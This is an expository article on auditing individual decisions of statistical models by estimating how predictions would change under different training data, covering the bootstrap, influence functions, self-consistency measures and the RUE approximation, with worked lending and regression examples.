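# Estimating how a model's predictions would change under different training data, and auditing individual decisions with the result

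## What is estimated, and what it tells an auditor

Lenders and hospitals use statistical models to predict, for example, how likely an applicant is to repay a loan or a patient to return to hospital within a month. Each model is fitted to records of past cases. Those records might have been different if other borrowers had applied or a clerk had mistyped different entries, and the model would then have scored some people differently. A family of statistical methods estimates how each prediction would have changed, and an auditor can use the estimates to examine a single decision. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) start from the concern that machine learning now informs decisions about people's jobs, savings, health and safety, and that those decisions might have come out differently because of chance in data collection.

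### From records to a decision

Suppose a lender has records of 50 past borrowers whose circumstances match those of a new applicant, and 31 of them repaid while 19 defaulted. The 50 records are the *training set*, and each record is a training example. An example normally pairs a list of features (income, debts, years in a job) with an outcome. Because these borrowers' features match, only the outcome matters here, recorded as 1 for a loan repaid and 0 for a default.

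The model here is a single adjustable number, θ, which is the score for everyone in the group. Adjustable numbers like this are called *parameters*, and a large neural network has billions of them. The *loss* measures how badly a given θ fits an example. A common choice is the squared difference (y − θ)², where y is the outcome. Training finds the θ that minimizes the total loss over all 50 examples. With squared loss, that θ is the average outcome, 31/50, so the applicant's *prediction* is 0.62. The lender approves anyone who scores at or above the *decision threshold* of 0.60. The applicant scores slightly above it, so the *decision* is approval.

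Two further terms describe how the loss behaves near the fitted θ. The *gradient* is its slope, the rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. Each example has its own gradient, here 2(θ − y). At θ = 0.62, a repaid loan contributes −0.76 and a default +1.24. These contributions sum to zero over the 50 records, which is why training stops there. The *Hessian* is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. With one parameter it is a single number, here 100, or 2 for each record. With many parameters it is a table of second derivatives, one for each pair of parameters. When curvature is high, adding or removing one record hardly changes the parameter. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes this term as the resistance of the other training points to the removal of one.

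The *learning procedure* is everything that turns a training set into a model: the type of model, the loss, the optimiser that searches for good parameters, and all the settings. It also includes any preliminary step that uses the data, such as discarding features that seem irrelevant.

### The prediction as a function of the data

All the methods rest on one piece of notation. Give each of the n training examples a weight and collect the weights in a list, w = (w₁, …, wₙ). The learning procedure then minimises the weighted total

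w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ),

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i. (Many procedures add a penalty on large parameter values, which the weights leave alone.) A weight of 1 counts an example once, 2 counts it twice and 0 leaves it out. Now write f(w) for the prediction that the resulting model gives the applicant. The actual training set has w = 1 for every example, so f(1, …, 1) is the score that the applicant actually received. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, build the same function in two steps: a learning algorithm turns weights into a model, and a measurement turns the model into one number.

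For the lender, f(w) is a weighted average, Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. Almost no model used in practice has such a simple formula. Computing f exactly at a new w generally requires retraining the model, which may take seconds or months, and much of the research in this field is about how to avoid it. The notation also implies that each w gives one prediction. But many learning procedures involve random choices, such as the order of the data, so training twice on identical data gives two different models unless those choices are fixed beforehand.

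### Three counterfactual questions

**A fresh sample.** An auditor can estimate what the score would have been if the lender's files had held 50 other borrowers from the same population. This shows whether the decision is arbitrary, in the sense that it depended on who happened to be in the files. No choice of w can express this exactly, because a fresh sample would contain people who are not in the training set. The *bootstrap* approximates a fresh sample by drawing 50 records at random from the existing 50, with replacement, and weighting each record by the number of times it is drawn. For this applicant, about 33 per cent of such draws contain fewer than 30 repaid loans, and the lender would have refused the application after each of those.

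*Prediction instability* is the variation in one person's prediction across models trained on different samples from the same population. When the decision matters more than the score, a natural summary is self-consistency, the probability that two such models give the person the same decision. Here it is about 56 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected if each decision were a coin toss.

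Anyone who redraws the training data has to repeat the whole learning procedure on each new sample, or the result will understate the instability. Efron and Gong (1983), in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, examined a rule for predicting which of 155 hepatitis patients would die. The rule used four predictors, chosen from 19 candidates by a three-stage screening. When Efron and Gong repeated all three stages on 500 bootstrap samples, the four predictors were chosen again in only 37, 48, 35 and 59 per cent of the samples. Refitting only the coefficients of the original four would not have shown how much the choice of predictors varied.

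**Removing named examples** shows what the score would have been without particular records. The auditor sets their weights to 0 and leaves the rest at 1. Suppose ten of the 50 loans came from one branch, and eight of those ten borrowers repaid. Without that branch the score is 23/40, or 0.575, and the lender refuses. The auditor learns from this which data led to the decision. Yet no single record was decisive, since dropping one repaid loan lowers the score only to 0.612. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that related examples generally act as a group, and that their joint effect can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

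Koh and Liang trained a model to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days, using data on about 20,000 diabetic patients with 127 features each. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. But when Koh and Liang estimated the effect of every training example on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example. Koh and Liang had planted the fault themselves, so the experiment shows that the method can find a known defect, but it is weaker evidence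 about defects that nobody suspects. Influence also doesn't prove that a record is bad, since the borrowers at the lender's branch may simply have been good payers.

**The most damaging change of limited size.** The auditor sets a limit on the size of the change, for example 5 per cent of the file, and looks for the weights within that limit that push f(w) furthest towards the other side of the threshold. Equivalently, the auditor can look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Removing three repaid loans reverses the applicant's decision by lowering the score to 28/47, or 0.596; removing two leaves it at 0.604. The notation also covers altered records, by setting the original's weight to 0 and adding a changed copy with weight 1. Two repaid loans wrongly entered as defaults would have lowered the score to 0.58. If changing a few records is enough to reverse the decision, a few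 bad records could have caused it, but this doesn't show that they did.

A prediction that survives resampling can still be reversed by removing a few records. If the lender has 5,000 records with the same repayment rate, the share of bootstrap draws that reverse the decision falls from 33 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Yet removing just 251 well-chosen records, about 5 per cent of the file, still reverses it, compared with 6 per cent before. More data makes the decision more stable under resampling because random gains and losses cancel, but a worst-case change consists entirely of losses. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) documents the same gap in published economics, where removing less than 1 per cent of a sample reversed certain findings from high-profile studies even though their standard errors, the usual measure of sampling variation, were small. *Could dropping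 a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the idea to gene-expression studies and measures robustness by the smallest share of observations whose removal is predicted to change a conclusion.

Deliberate tampering can reverse a prediction with even smaller changes to the training data. Koh and Liang trained the top layer of an image classifier on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, then altered training pictures by amounts too small to see. Altering one picture, chosen separately for each test image, reversed the prediction on 57 per cent of the 591 test images that the classifier had got right. Altering ten pictures per test image reversed all but one.

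### Instability, error and noise

Prediction instability is easy to confuse with several other properties of a model, and an auditor who does so will draw the wrong conclusion about the applicant.

*Accuracy* concerns whether predictions match outcomes, and a stable prediction can still be wrong. If the lender's files omit everyone it turned away in earlier years, every fresh sample from the same source has the same gap, and the models will agree with one another about people they all misjudge. An unstable prediction can also turn out right, as it will if the applicant repays. How well instability warns of error therefore has to be tested by experiment. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, trained small neural networks on eight standard data sets and checked whether their estimate of instability was higher for predictions that missed the true value by more than a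 set tolerance. They measured this by the probability that a bad prediction gets a higher score than a good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The estimate generally beat three alternatives, and on data about the energy efficiency of buildings it separated bad predictions from good ones well at every tolerance. On data from a power plant, none of the four methods reached 0.56. Instability is thus a fair warning of error on some problems and close to useless on others, and an auditor can't tell which from the score alone.

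*Calibration* is a property of groups. If a model is calibrated, about 62 per cent of the people it scores at 0.62 repay. Two calibrated models can still give the same applicant different scores, such as 0.62 and 0.55, because they group people differently.

*Noise in the outcome* is the uncertainty that would remain if the lender knew the true repayment rate exactly. Schulam and Saria write the outcome as y = f(x) + ε, where x stands for the person's features and ε for chance. They calculate the total uncertainty by adding the variance of the prediction across resampled training sets to the variance of ε. For the applicant, a single outcome has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, and the score's variance across samples is a fiftieth of that. Training on a hundred times as many records would divide the score's variance by a hundred but leave the outcome's variance unchanged. Even with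 a perfectly stable score of 0.62, 38 in 100 such borrowers default, and an auditor can't learn from the score's stability whether this applicant will be one of them.

*Sensitivity to the applicant's own features* is how much the score would change if, for example, the applicant earned a little more. This test changes the person's inputs and holds the model fixed, while a training-data counterfactual changes the model and holds the inputs fixed. A score can be insensitive to income but change a lot under different training data, or the reverse. Some audits vary both the inputs and the model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) samples several models from the distribution that training produces, evaluates them on slightly altered copies of the person's data, and combines the results into one measure of consistency. A low value can come from differences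 between the models or from the altered inputs, so an auditor needs to check which.

*Same Model, Different People* (2026) defines *predictive multiplicity* as the existence of near-equally accurate models that assign conflicting predictions to the same individual. Sampling variation can produce such models, and so can other factors, such as a different choice of model type.

### How the methods developed

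Interest in the effect of single data points began in robust statistics, with concern about outliers. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace it to linear regression, where one sufficiently extreme point can pull a least-squares line arbitrarily far from the rest of the data. In the 1940s and 1950s, Maurice Quenouille and John Tukey developed the *jackknife*, which recomputes a statistic with each observation left out in turn and uses the results to estimate the statistic's bias and variance. In 1972 Louis Jaeckel replaced the deletion with an infinitesimal reduction in an observation's weight, which requires only the derivative of the statistic with respect to that weight and no recomputation.

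A few years later, *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) presented the bootstrap as a more basic idea than the jackknife and showed that the jackknife is a linear approximation to it. This approximation fails for the sample median, which jumps from one observation to the next as the weights change. The jackknife gives the wrong variance for the median however large the sample, while the bootstrap gives the right one. Later methods that replace retraining with derivatives also trade accuracy for speed.

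The statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure of how much a regression changes when one case is removed. He later argued in *Assessment of Local Influence* (Cook, 1986) that deletion is too blunt because it treats a case as either entirely sound or entirely worthless. He compared two cases whose deletion had identical effects, and showed that slightly reducing a case's weight had almost no effect for one but a substantial effect for the other. He also varied all the weights at once and derived the combination of small changes with the greatest local effect, an early form of the worst-case question. *Assessing influence on predictions from generalized linear models* (Thomas and Cook, 1990) applied the method to one specified prediction, whereas earlier work had mostly examined the fitted model as a whole.

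For decades, these tools were used mainly on small data sets; one well-known study from 1980 had 24 observations and ten parameters. Koh and Liang brought them into machine learning. They studied the influence function, which is the rate at which a prediction changes as the weight of one training example changes, and showed how to compute it without writing out the Hessian. In their first test, which had 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, the estimates closely matched the actual changes when they removed examples and retrained.

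Koh and Liang wanted to explain predictions and debug data sets. Two years later, Schulam and Saria used the same mathematics for what they described as an audit, which takes a fixed model and one case at a time and estimates how much the prediction would have changed if the training data had been different. They observed that a low average error can hide large errors on individual cases, and that most methods for measuring uncertainty have to be built in before training starts, so an auditor can't apply them to an existing model. Their method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), uses the finished model's gradients and Hessian to approximate the bootstrap.

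## Retraining on resampled data

RUE approximates the results of retraining a model on resampled data, so an auditor doesn't have to retrain it. The retraining procedure is simple, and anyone with the training data, the code and enough computing time can run it directly.

### The procedure

To audit one decision with the bootstrap, the auditor:

1. checks that the person's own record is not among the n training examples, since otherwise most of the retrained models will already have seen the outcome;
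2. draws n examples at random from the training set, returning each one before drawing the next;
3. runs the whole learning procedure on the draw, including any tuning of settings or choice of features;
4. records the new model's prediction for the person, and the decision that follows from it;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until there are B models, then summarises how much their predictions vary.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) splits the data into training and test sets before any resampling. All B models then make decisions about the same held-out people, so thousands of cases can be audited with one batch of retraining.

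The *plug-in principle* justifies this resampling. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe it as the key intuition behind the bootstrap. The training set stands in for the population, so the variation across resamples of the training set estimates the variation across new samples from the population.

### Distinct records and the size of the draw

A bootstrap draw of n examples contains repeats, so it leaves some examples out. One pick misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n picks miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. For the lender's 50 records, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.364. As n grows, it approaches 1/e, about 0.368. A draw therefore includes about 63 per cent of the distinct examples on average, or about 32 of the lender's 50 borrowers.

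The omissions do no harm to a simple average. A record drawn twice counts twice, and the variance of the average across draws is 0.62 × 0.38 / 50, exactly what fresh samples would give if the true repayment rate were 0.62. But a flexible model that can fit every training example perfectly gains little from a second copy of a record, so it behaves more as if its training set had shrunk. Omissions also matter when a prediction depends on very few records. In the hospital data that Koh and Liang altered, only one of the four remaining children had avoided readmission. A bootstrap draw omits that child 37 per cent of the time, leaving the model with no example of a child who avoided readmission.

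An auditor can reduce the computation for each retraining by drawing fewer than n examples, but the result then estimates how decisions would vary for a lender with fewer records. For the lender with 5,000 records, retraining on draws of 500 reverses the applicant's approval about 17 per cent of the time, against 0.2 per cent for full-size draws. If the score is an average, the auditor can correct its variance by multiplying it by m/n, where m is the size of the draw. There is no equally simple correction for the share of decisions that a decision tree reverses.

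In another variant, the auditor keeps every example and gives each a random positive weight instead of a whole-number count such as 0, 1 or 2. The weights average 1. Jain and Bates draw them from a Dirichlet distribution when they retrain neural networks, because they expect a network to learn the training data better if it sees every example.

### Measures of disagreement

After retraining, the auditor has B scores for the same person. The most direct summary is their *variance*, the sum of squared differences from the average score, divided by B − 1. Variance does not depend on the approval threshold. Scores that range from 0.75 to 0.95 across models have a large variance, even though the lender approves the applicant every time. Scores between 0.59 and 0.61 have a tiny variance but can split evenly between approvals and refusals.

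Cooper and colleagues therefore work with decisions. Let B₀ be the number of models that refuse the applicant and B₁ the number that approve. They first define a variance for decisions as the average cost of a disagreement between two models, which equals (C₀₁ + C₁₀)B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)), where C₀₁ and C₁₀ are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. This has an awkward property. Costs of 1 and 3 imply the same decision threshold as costs of 0.5 and 1.5, but the first pair doubles the variance. Removing the costs leaves self-consistency, which the auditor can compute from the same counts:

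self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

The formula gives the fraction of pairs of models that agree. Among B models there are B(B − 1) ordered pairs of different models, and 2B₀B₁ of those pairs disagree. If 71 of 101 models approve an applicant and 30 refuse, then 2 × 71 × 30 = 4,260 of the 10,100 pairs disagree, and self-consistency is 0.578. Even though about 70 per cent of the models approve the applicant, two models chosen at random agree only slightly more often than two fair coin tosses would.

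*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes the *conflict ratio*, which is easier to explain to the person concerned. It is the share of models that give the minority prediction, here 30/101, or 0.297. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Frohnapfel and colleagues count only models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best one, whereas Cooper and colleagues count every model that the learning procedure produces.

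| Split of 101 decisions | Self-consistency | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 101 to 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 91 to 10 | 0.820 | 0.099 |
| 71 to 30 | 0.578 | 0.297 |
| 51 to 50 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

Frohnapfel and colleagues summarize a whole data set with *δ-ambiguity*, the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ. If 12 applicants in 100 have a conflict ratio above 0.4, the 0.4-ambiguity is 0.12. Setting δ to 0 gives an older measure, which counts everyone for whom at least one model's prediction differs from the rest. That measure treats one differing prediction among thousands of models the same as an even split.

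### How many models an audit needs

The number of models, B, limits how precisely an audit can estimate one person's refusal rate. For the applicant with 50 matching records, whose refusal rate is 33 per cent, an audit with 101 models has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. Its estimate could easily fall anywhere from 24 to 42 per cent, which corresponds to a self-consistency anywhere from 0.64 down to 0.51. With 1,000 models, the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

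Rare reversals are harder to find. If 0.2 per cent of draws reverse a decision, an audit with 101 models has an 82 per cent chance of finding none and reporting perfect self-consistency. Even if all 101 models agree, the reversal rate could still be as high as 2.9 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* points out that two groups of models of the same size, trained in the same way, can give the same person different answers when the case is close. If 45 per cent of all possible models would refuse an applicant, the majority of a random 101 will still refuse about 16 per cent of the time.

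Cooper and colleagues use 101 models in most of their experiments, within the range of 50 to 200 that Efron and Tibshirani recommended. When they trained more, the distribution of self-consistency across the test set stayed much the same. This supports using 101 models to describe a population, where the errors for thousands of people largely cancel, but it gives less assurance to an auditor resolving a single complaint.

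Raising B, the number of resamples, can't make up for a small training set. The auditor sees only one file of 50 borrowers, and a slightly different file could give a very different refusal rate. If 33 of the lender's borrowers had repaid instead of 31, the rate would have been about 15 per cent instead of 33 per cent, even with unlimited resamples.

### Measurements on two standard data sets

Cooper and colleagues ran the procedure on data sets often used in fairness research. COMPAS holds 6,167 records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Old Adult holds 30,162 census records, and the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000. For each of ten random splits into training and test data, they retrained on 101 resamples. They fixed the settings beforehand and avoided optimisers that take random steps, to isolate the effect of the data. Because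 they trained their own models, the results are not direct evidence about the commercial risk score that COMPAS is named after.

With random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, about half of the COMPAS test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority on each case. Nearly a quarter of the cases were close to 0.5, so the decisions for those people depended almost entirely on the random draw of training data. The usual fairness statistics did not reveal this, since the models' average error rates differed little between white and non-white defendants.

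Self-consistency on COMPAS was almost the same for the two racial groups. On Old Adult, most people scored above 0.9, but men's decisions were much less stable than women's. Averaged over the possible levels of self-consistency, the gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions was 0.127 on Old Adult and 0.007 on COMPAS. Men's decisions on Old Adult were probably less stable because far more men are near the income threshold. The forests predicted a high income for 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women, and made more than twice as many errors on men.

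The type of model mattered at least as much as the group. The table shows the percentage of test cases with self-consistency below 0.75, the threshold Cooper and colleagues set for their own ensemble to abstain.

| Test cases | Logistic regression | Random forest | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white | 23.2 | 53.9 | 62.3 |
| COMPAS, white | 22.1 | 53.6 | 64.2 |
| Old Adult, women | 1.8 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
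| Old Adult, men | 4.4 | 28.4 | 37.7 |

The forests' extra instability did not come with better accuracy. On COMPAS, logistic regression was wrong about 33 per cent of the time, random forests about 36 per cent and single decision trees more than 38. The forests fit their training data far better, with accuracy in the mid-90s against the low 70s for logistic regression. A model that fits its training records so closely will change more when those records change. If an auditor finds that someone's decision is unstable under a forest, that may therefore be a reason not to use the forest, rather than evidence that the person's case is inherently hard to decide.

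These figures exclude any variation from tuning because the settings stayed fixed. Efron and Gong's hepatitis example suggests that this variation can be large. If an institution tunes its model on the same data, its decisions will probably be less stable than a fixed-settings audit indicates.

### Resamples compared with entirely new data

Cooper and colleagues had only one dataset per task, so they had to rely on the plug-in principle. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested the principle by comparing bootstrap draws with independently drawn training sets. They also varied the models' settings in all their tests, so their conflict ratios reflect the effects of both the data and the settings. But the settings varied in the same way in every condition, so differences between conditions reflect the data.

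Their first test used artificial data with a known answer. Half the points came from two well-separated clusters, one for each label, and the other half from a region where both labels were equally common. In that region the true conflict ratio is 0.5, and elsewhere it is 0. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained decision trees in four ways:

- 10,000 trees on one fixed set of 8,000 points;
- 200 trees, each on 800 points drawn with replacement from those 8,000;
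- 10,000 trees on draws of the same kind;
- 10,000 trees, each on 8,000 entirely new points.

Training every tree on the same data made their predictions match far too often and badly underestimated the conflict in the mixed region. Training each tree on new data recovered the true values. The bootstrap came close even with 200 trees, and fell short only in identifying the most evenly split cases.

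The second test used survey records of about 1.8 million Californians, with employment as the outcome. This was enough data for Frohnapfel and colleagues to give each of 253 trees its own 7,000 new records. They compared this with using one fixed set of 7,000, taking bootstrap draws of 2,800 and 4,200 from that set, hiding one of the 13 features from each tree, and adding a little noise to the features. The fixed set again revealed the least conflict, and hiding a feature also did poorly. Adding noise worked about as well as resampling. Both bootstrap sizes produced a higher 0.4-ambiguity than entirely new data did.

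Frohnapfel and colleagues treat a higher figure as better because they want to find everyone on whom comparable models might disagree. For an auditor who wants to know whether a new training set of the same size would change a decision, the excess is an overestimate. Small draws are a probable cause. A draw of 2,800 from 7,000 holds about 2,300 distinct records, a third of the file, and a draw of 4,200 holds about 3,160. In the artificial test, each draw was a tenth the size of the file. For a simple average, draws that small would make the spread of scores about three times as wide as full-size draws would.

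Small draws exaggerate disagreement, but the artificial test still came out slightly too low, so something must work in the other direction. All the bootstrap draws come from one file, which suppresses disagreement. If one label happens to predominate in a patch of that file, most of the trees will learn the patch and make the same predictions there. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the data, so an auditor can't assume that they cancel.

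The accuracy margin was also generous, since both tests accepted any model within 10 percentage points of the best. In the survey test, the best tree was right 77.6 per cent of the time, so a tree with 67.6 per cent accuracy qualified. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 53 per cent of the time, so the weakest accepted tree had lost about two fifths of the best tree's advantage over that rule. Two models whose accuracy differs by 10 points must disagree on at least 10 per cent of cases, so some of the disagreement follows from the margin itself. A person refused by the weaker model would have a poor argument that an equally good model had been available.

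The main result doesn't depend on that margin. Frohnapfel and colleagues repeated the survey test with boosted trees and small neural networks, admitting only models within 2 points of the best, and still found more conflict when they varied the training data than when they kept it fixed. In further tests on other data sets and five types of model, bootstrapping gave higher ambiguity in nearly all cases. No one has yet tested how closely full-size draws, combined with a narrow margin, would match new data.

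Frohnapfel and colleagues also checked how many conflicting predictions a modest number of models misses. For sparse decision trees, an existing algorithm can list every tree within a given margin of the best. On a simplified version of COMPAS, it listed more than two million trees, and at least one gave a conflicting prediction for 52 per cent of people. With 500 retrained trees, the figure was 48 per cent. A small collection therefore finds most of the people with conflicting predictions, though they warn that a conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the models were too similar.

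### Neural networks, cost and random seeds

Retraining small models takes little computing. Cooper and colleagues trained several million of them in about ten hours of computing, although on their largest data sets they kept to three simple types of model because each experiment needed thousands. For a neural network, training on 101 resamples takes about 101 times as much computing as the original training. When Jain and Bates compared the effect of resampling with the effect of random seeds, they trained ten networks on each of ten resamples for each task, plus ten more on the original data. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training pictures, they used four instead of ten because of the computing required. Four models can show that disagreement exists, but they are too few to measure one person's self-consistency precisely. If three approve and one refuses, the formula gives a self-consistency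 of 0.5, and an even split gives 0.33.

Many teams already have a *deep ensemble*, which is several copies of a network trained on the same data with different *random seeds* (the numbers that determine the starting parameters and the order of the examples). If disagreement among these copies could replace disagreement among models trained on bootstrap resamples, an audit would need almost no extra computation, so it matters whether resampling the data adds anything beyond changing the seed.

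Early work found that resampling the training data did not improve an ensemble's predictions. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) reports that resampled image classifiers gained less from being combined than classifiers with different starting parameters did. Training on 31,500 unique pictures, about 63 per cent of the original set, reduced accuracy by about as much as resampling did, which suggested that the missing pictures were the main cause. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) also reports worse performance with resampling and trains every network on the full data. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of unique examples and still found no benefit over simpler ensembles, so missing data could not be the whole explanation. They questioned whether randomising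 the data was a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that bootstrap samples as large as the original dataset made the ensemble worse in every experiment.

These results are mostly about how to improve predictions. An ensemble trained without resampling can predict better and still reveal nothing about how a different training set would have changed a decision, because every member was trained on the same data. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) distinguishes variation between seeds, which would persist even with infinite data, from variation due to having a finite sample, and notes that many popular methods capture only the first. For some models, changing the seed has no effect. Ordinary logistic regression, for example, has a single best solution, so all its disagreement in the COMPAS experiments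 came from the data.

Jain and Bates measured how much resampling the training data adds to the disagreement between neural networks. They measured disagreement as the entropy (a standard index of uncertainty) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is zero when all the networks agree. They then split the total into a part due to the data and a part due to the seed. The data part was 0.21 times the seed part on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 0.42 times on news articles, 0.50 times on ImageNet and 0.55 times on pictures of skin lesions. By these figures, an ensemble that varies only the seed misses between about a sixth and a third of the total disagreement. The ImageNet ratio may be too high, because averaging over four networks leaves some seed noise that is counted as a data effect. The skin-lesion task, which had the largest ratio, had only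 900 training pictures and is the most like a medical audit.

Resampling need not reduce accuracy either, if it keeps every example. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, use a parametric bootstrap for networks that predict a quantity. It keeps every training input and replaces the recorded outcomes with outcomes simulated from the fitted model. This restores the variation due to the data, which an ordinary deep ensemble lacks. Jain and Bates's random weights also keep every example. An auditor who can train only ten networks could give each one its own example weights and its own seed. The spread of predictions would then reflect variation from both the data and the seed, with about the same computation as an ordinary ensemble of ten, but it would not show how much each contributed.

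## Approximating retraining from gradients and curvature

Giving every example its own weight also lets an auditor avoid retraining. Because weights can change by arbitrarily small amounts, the auditor can calculate how fast the fitted parameters change with each weight, using only the finished model and its training data. These rates can then be used to estimate the parameters that training would have produced under other weights.

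### The first-order estimate

Write θ(w) for the parameters that minimise the weighted total loss plus R(θ), the penalty on large parameter values if there is one. Write θ̂ for the parameters of the actual model, where every weight is 1. The slope is zero at a minimum, so

w₁∇ℓ₁(θ(w)) + … + wₙ∇ℓₙ(θ(w)) + ∇R(θ(w)) = 0,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. A slight increase in one weight, wᵢ, affects this sum in two ways. Example i counts for more, which adds its gradient, and the parameters move, which adds the Hessian H times the movement. The sum has to stay at zero, so the two effects cancel:

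∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) + H · ∂θ/∂wᵢ = 0, and therefore ∂θ/∂wᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).

The implicit function theorem guarantees that θ(w) exists near the actual weights and has this derivative, as long as the gradients are smooth and H is invertible. Now put the n gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix L. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

θ(w) ≈ θ̂ − H⁻¹L(w − 1),

where 1 stands for a list of n ones.

The influence function follows from the chain rule. As the weight of example i grows, the prediction f(x, θ) for a person with features x changes at the rate −∇f(x, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂). Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the leave-one-out effect is approximately the negative of this rate.

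Giordano and colleagues call the formula for θ(w) the infinitesimal jackknife and apply it to any weights an auditor might try. The formula also gives a variance for the prediction, the sum of the squared influences of all n examples. RUE puts random bootstrap weights into the same formula.

### A three-point example

Suppose the training set has three records, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4), each pairing a feature x with an outcome y. The model is a line through the origin, y = θx, with loss ½(θx − y)² and no penalty. Training gives θ̂ = Σxy/Σx² = 17/14, or 1.214, so the prediction for a person with x = 2 is 2.43. The Hessian of the summed loss is Σx² = 14. The records' loss gradients, x(θ̂x − y), are 0.214, 0.857 and −1.071.

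To estimate the effect of removing the third record, the auditor sets its weight to 0. The formula changes θ by −1.071/14, or −0.077, and the prediction falls by twice that amount, to 2.28. Retraining on the other two records, which lie exactly on the line y = x, would give θ = 1 and a prediction of 2.00. If the lender approves scores of 2.1 or more, retraining without the third record would reverse the approval, but the estimated score would still be approved.

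The cause is the record's *leverage*, its share of the total curvature, which is hᵢ = xᵢ²/H, or 9/14 for the third record. The approximation keeps the Hessian at 14, although removing the record reduces it to 5, so it moves θ too little. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) gives the exact correction for linear regression, which is to divide the approximate change by 1 − hᵢ. The approximation therefore misses a share of the true change equal to the leverage, here 64 per cent.

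| Record removed | Leverage | Approximate prediction | Exact prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| (3, 4) | 0.64 | 2.28 | 2.00 |

Adding further terms of the Taylor series narrows the gap slowly. For the third record, the second-order estimate is 2.18, the third-order 2.11 and the fourth-order 2.07, so detecting the reversal takes four terms. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) shows how to compute such terms efficiently and bound their error, but leaves experiments to later work.

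A *Newton step* is another remedy. It uses the same gradients but replaces H with the Hessian of the reweighted data, here 5 instead of 14. The result is exact for a linear model with squared loss. But each new set of weights requires its own matrix inversion, while the first-order formula uses one inverse for all of them.

### RUE line by line

Schulam and Saria's algorithm takes the gradients L, the Hessian H, a damping term λ, the number of draws b and the features of m people to audit. It then proceeds as follows:

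1. Add λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, giving H̃ = H + λI.
2. Compute A = H̃⁻¹L, which holds the response of the parameters to each example's weight.
3. Set w₀ to a list of n ones, the actual weights.
4. Set p₀ = w₀/n, so that every example has the same chance of being drawn.
5. Create an empty table with b rows and m columns.
6. Repeat lines 7 to 10 for each of the b draws.
7. Draw n examples with replacement, and let w be the number of times each one came up.
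8. Set θ* = θ̂ − A(w − w₀).
9. Go through the m people in turn.
10. Compute each person's prediction with the parameters θ* and store it in the table.
11. Return the variance of each column.

The square root of that variance is the person's uncertainty score. Line 8 replaces a training run with one matrix multiplication, so thousands of draws take little compute. More draws reduce the random error that limits an audit with 101 retrained models, but not the error in the approximation itself.

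For the three records, RUE's score at x = 2 is 0.20. This is somewhat low, since retraining on all 27 equally likely bootstrap draws gives predictions with a standard deviation of 0.24. The error is much larger for reversals at the threshold of 2.1. Eight of the 27 draws omit the third record, and retraining on any of them gives a prediction of 2.00 and a refusal. RUE's approximation gives a prediction below 2.1 for only one draw, so its estimate of the reversal rate is about 4 per cent, while the true bootstrap rate is 30 per cent.

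### Damping

The loss of a neural network is often nearly flat in some directions around the fitted parameters, and it can curve downwards if training stopped early. In a nearly flat direction, H⁻¹ turns a small gradient into a very large step, and in a downward-curving direction it reverses the step. Adding λ raises the curvature equally in every direction, which is equivalent to adding a squared penalty on the parameters, so the auditor estimates the instability of a slightly more rigid model.

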